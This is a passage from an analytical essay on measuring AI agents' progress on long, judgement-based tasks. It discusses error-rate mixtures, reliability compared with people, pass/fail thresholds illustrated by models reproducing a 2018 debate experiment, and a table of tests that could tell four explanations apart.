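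The error rate may only appear to fall during a task, because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose the error rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of 16 hours. Success averages 45 percent on four-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then predict 20 percent on eight-hour tasks, but the actual average is 36 percent, because nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a horizon curve can't distinguish this mixture from an error rate that really falls.

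Zhao then tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one, as the constant-rate model assumes. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of 24 or 48 simple calculations, with the same first 24 in both. In the first experiment, it got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. A second model had a larger drop with longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The experiments used arithmetic exercises rather than office work. Long projects also come with more material to read, though, so splitting one into short, self-contained pieces might reduce errors even if the total work stayed the same.

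Most agent failures seem to come from something about the task that makes the agent fail every time, which could be a missing fact or a skill it never learned. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83 percent of sets of repeated runs on METR's tasks were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected by chance. If most failures were random slips, repeated attempts at the same task would often have different outcomes.

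People fail at long tasks too, so 99 percent reliability may be an unfair standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. The faster figure probably overstates progress, because when the reliability curves for models and people have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves their crossing point a long way. For most judgement tasks, nobody has measured how reliable people are.

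### Progress below the bar

Pass/fail grading can make steady progress look like a plateau, as it does in some training studies. Suppose the quality of a model's work varies around an average that rises by one standard deviation per generation, and an expert accepts only work at least four standard deviations above the first generation's average. The expert would accept 0.003, 0.1, 2, 16 and 50 percent of the work from the first five generations, respectively. A client would see almost no progress over the first three generations, even though average quality rose by the same amount each time.

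In 2026 a researcher looked for this effect by asking 12 OpenAI models, spanning three years of progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. A correct program trains a small network, the judge, to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false one, and both use a search algorithm to choose their moves. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

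If only complete reproductions count, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, after which most succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which could define the digit classifier but not the rest. One of o1's three attempts contained a real search and a real debate. The programs o3 wrote looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the debate into a cooperative game. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

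The researcher also argues that the task would have looked impossible to verify in 2023, because the attempts were all so bad that no checker could have ranked them. This challenges the training explanation, because some tasks that seem to lack a usable reward today may gain one once models do them well enough for a grader to tell better attempts from worse ones.

One task with three attempts per model is weak evidence, since a model that succeeds half the time would fail all three attempts one time in eight. Newer models may also have learned from the original paper, which had been public for years, or from similar code. And the task isn't one of contextual judgement, because the researcher could list everything a correct program needs, which nobody could do for choosing a good research question. *The AI Progress Paradox* gives self-driving cars as an example of a problem whose requirements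 appear only gradually. Engineers can't find out how a car handles emergency crews until it can stay in its lane. On a problem like that, a model could meet more and more of the known requirements while new ones kept appearing.

The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for the threshold explanation, because people graded paid work, and newer models ranked higher well before much of their work was acceptable. Results from METR's evaluation-design task fit the same pattern.

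### What would count against each explanation

Researchers could test all four explanations on one set of judgement tasks. They would need several generations of models, runs with and without an insider's briefing, repeated attempts at each task, and grades finer than accept or reject.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | A rate gap, which narrows where developers find a reward that is hard to exploit | Judgement tasks with no usable reward improve as fast as checkable tasks over several generations |
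| Missing context | A level gap, which closes when somebody supplies the facts | Models with a full briefing trail equally briefed people by as much as before |
| Reliability | A level gap, which grows with the length of the job and the success rate it requires | Repeated attempts at the same task nearly always have the same outcome, or the gap is just as large on short tasks |
| Thresholds | An apparent plateau followed by a jump in accepted work, while finer grades rise steadily | Partial credit and head-to-head rankings also stay flat from one generation to the next |
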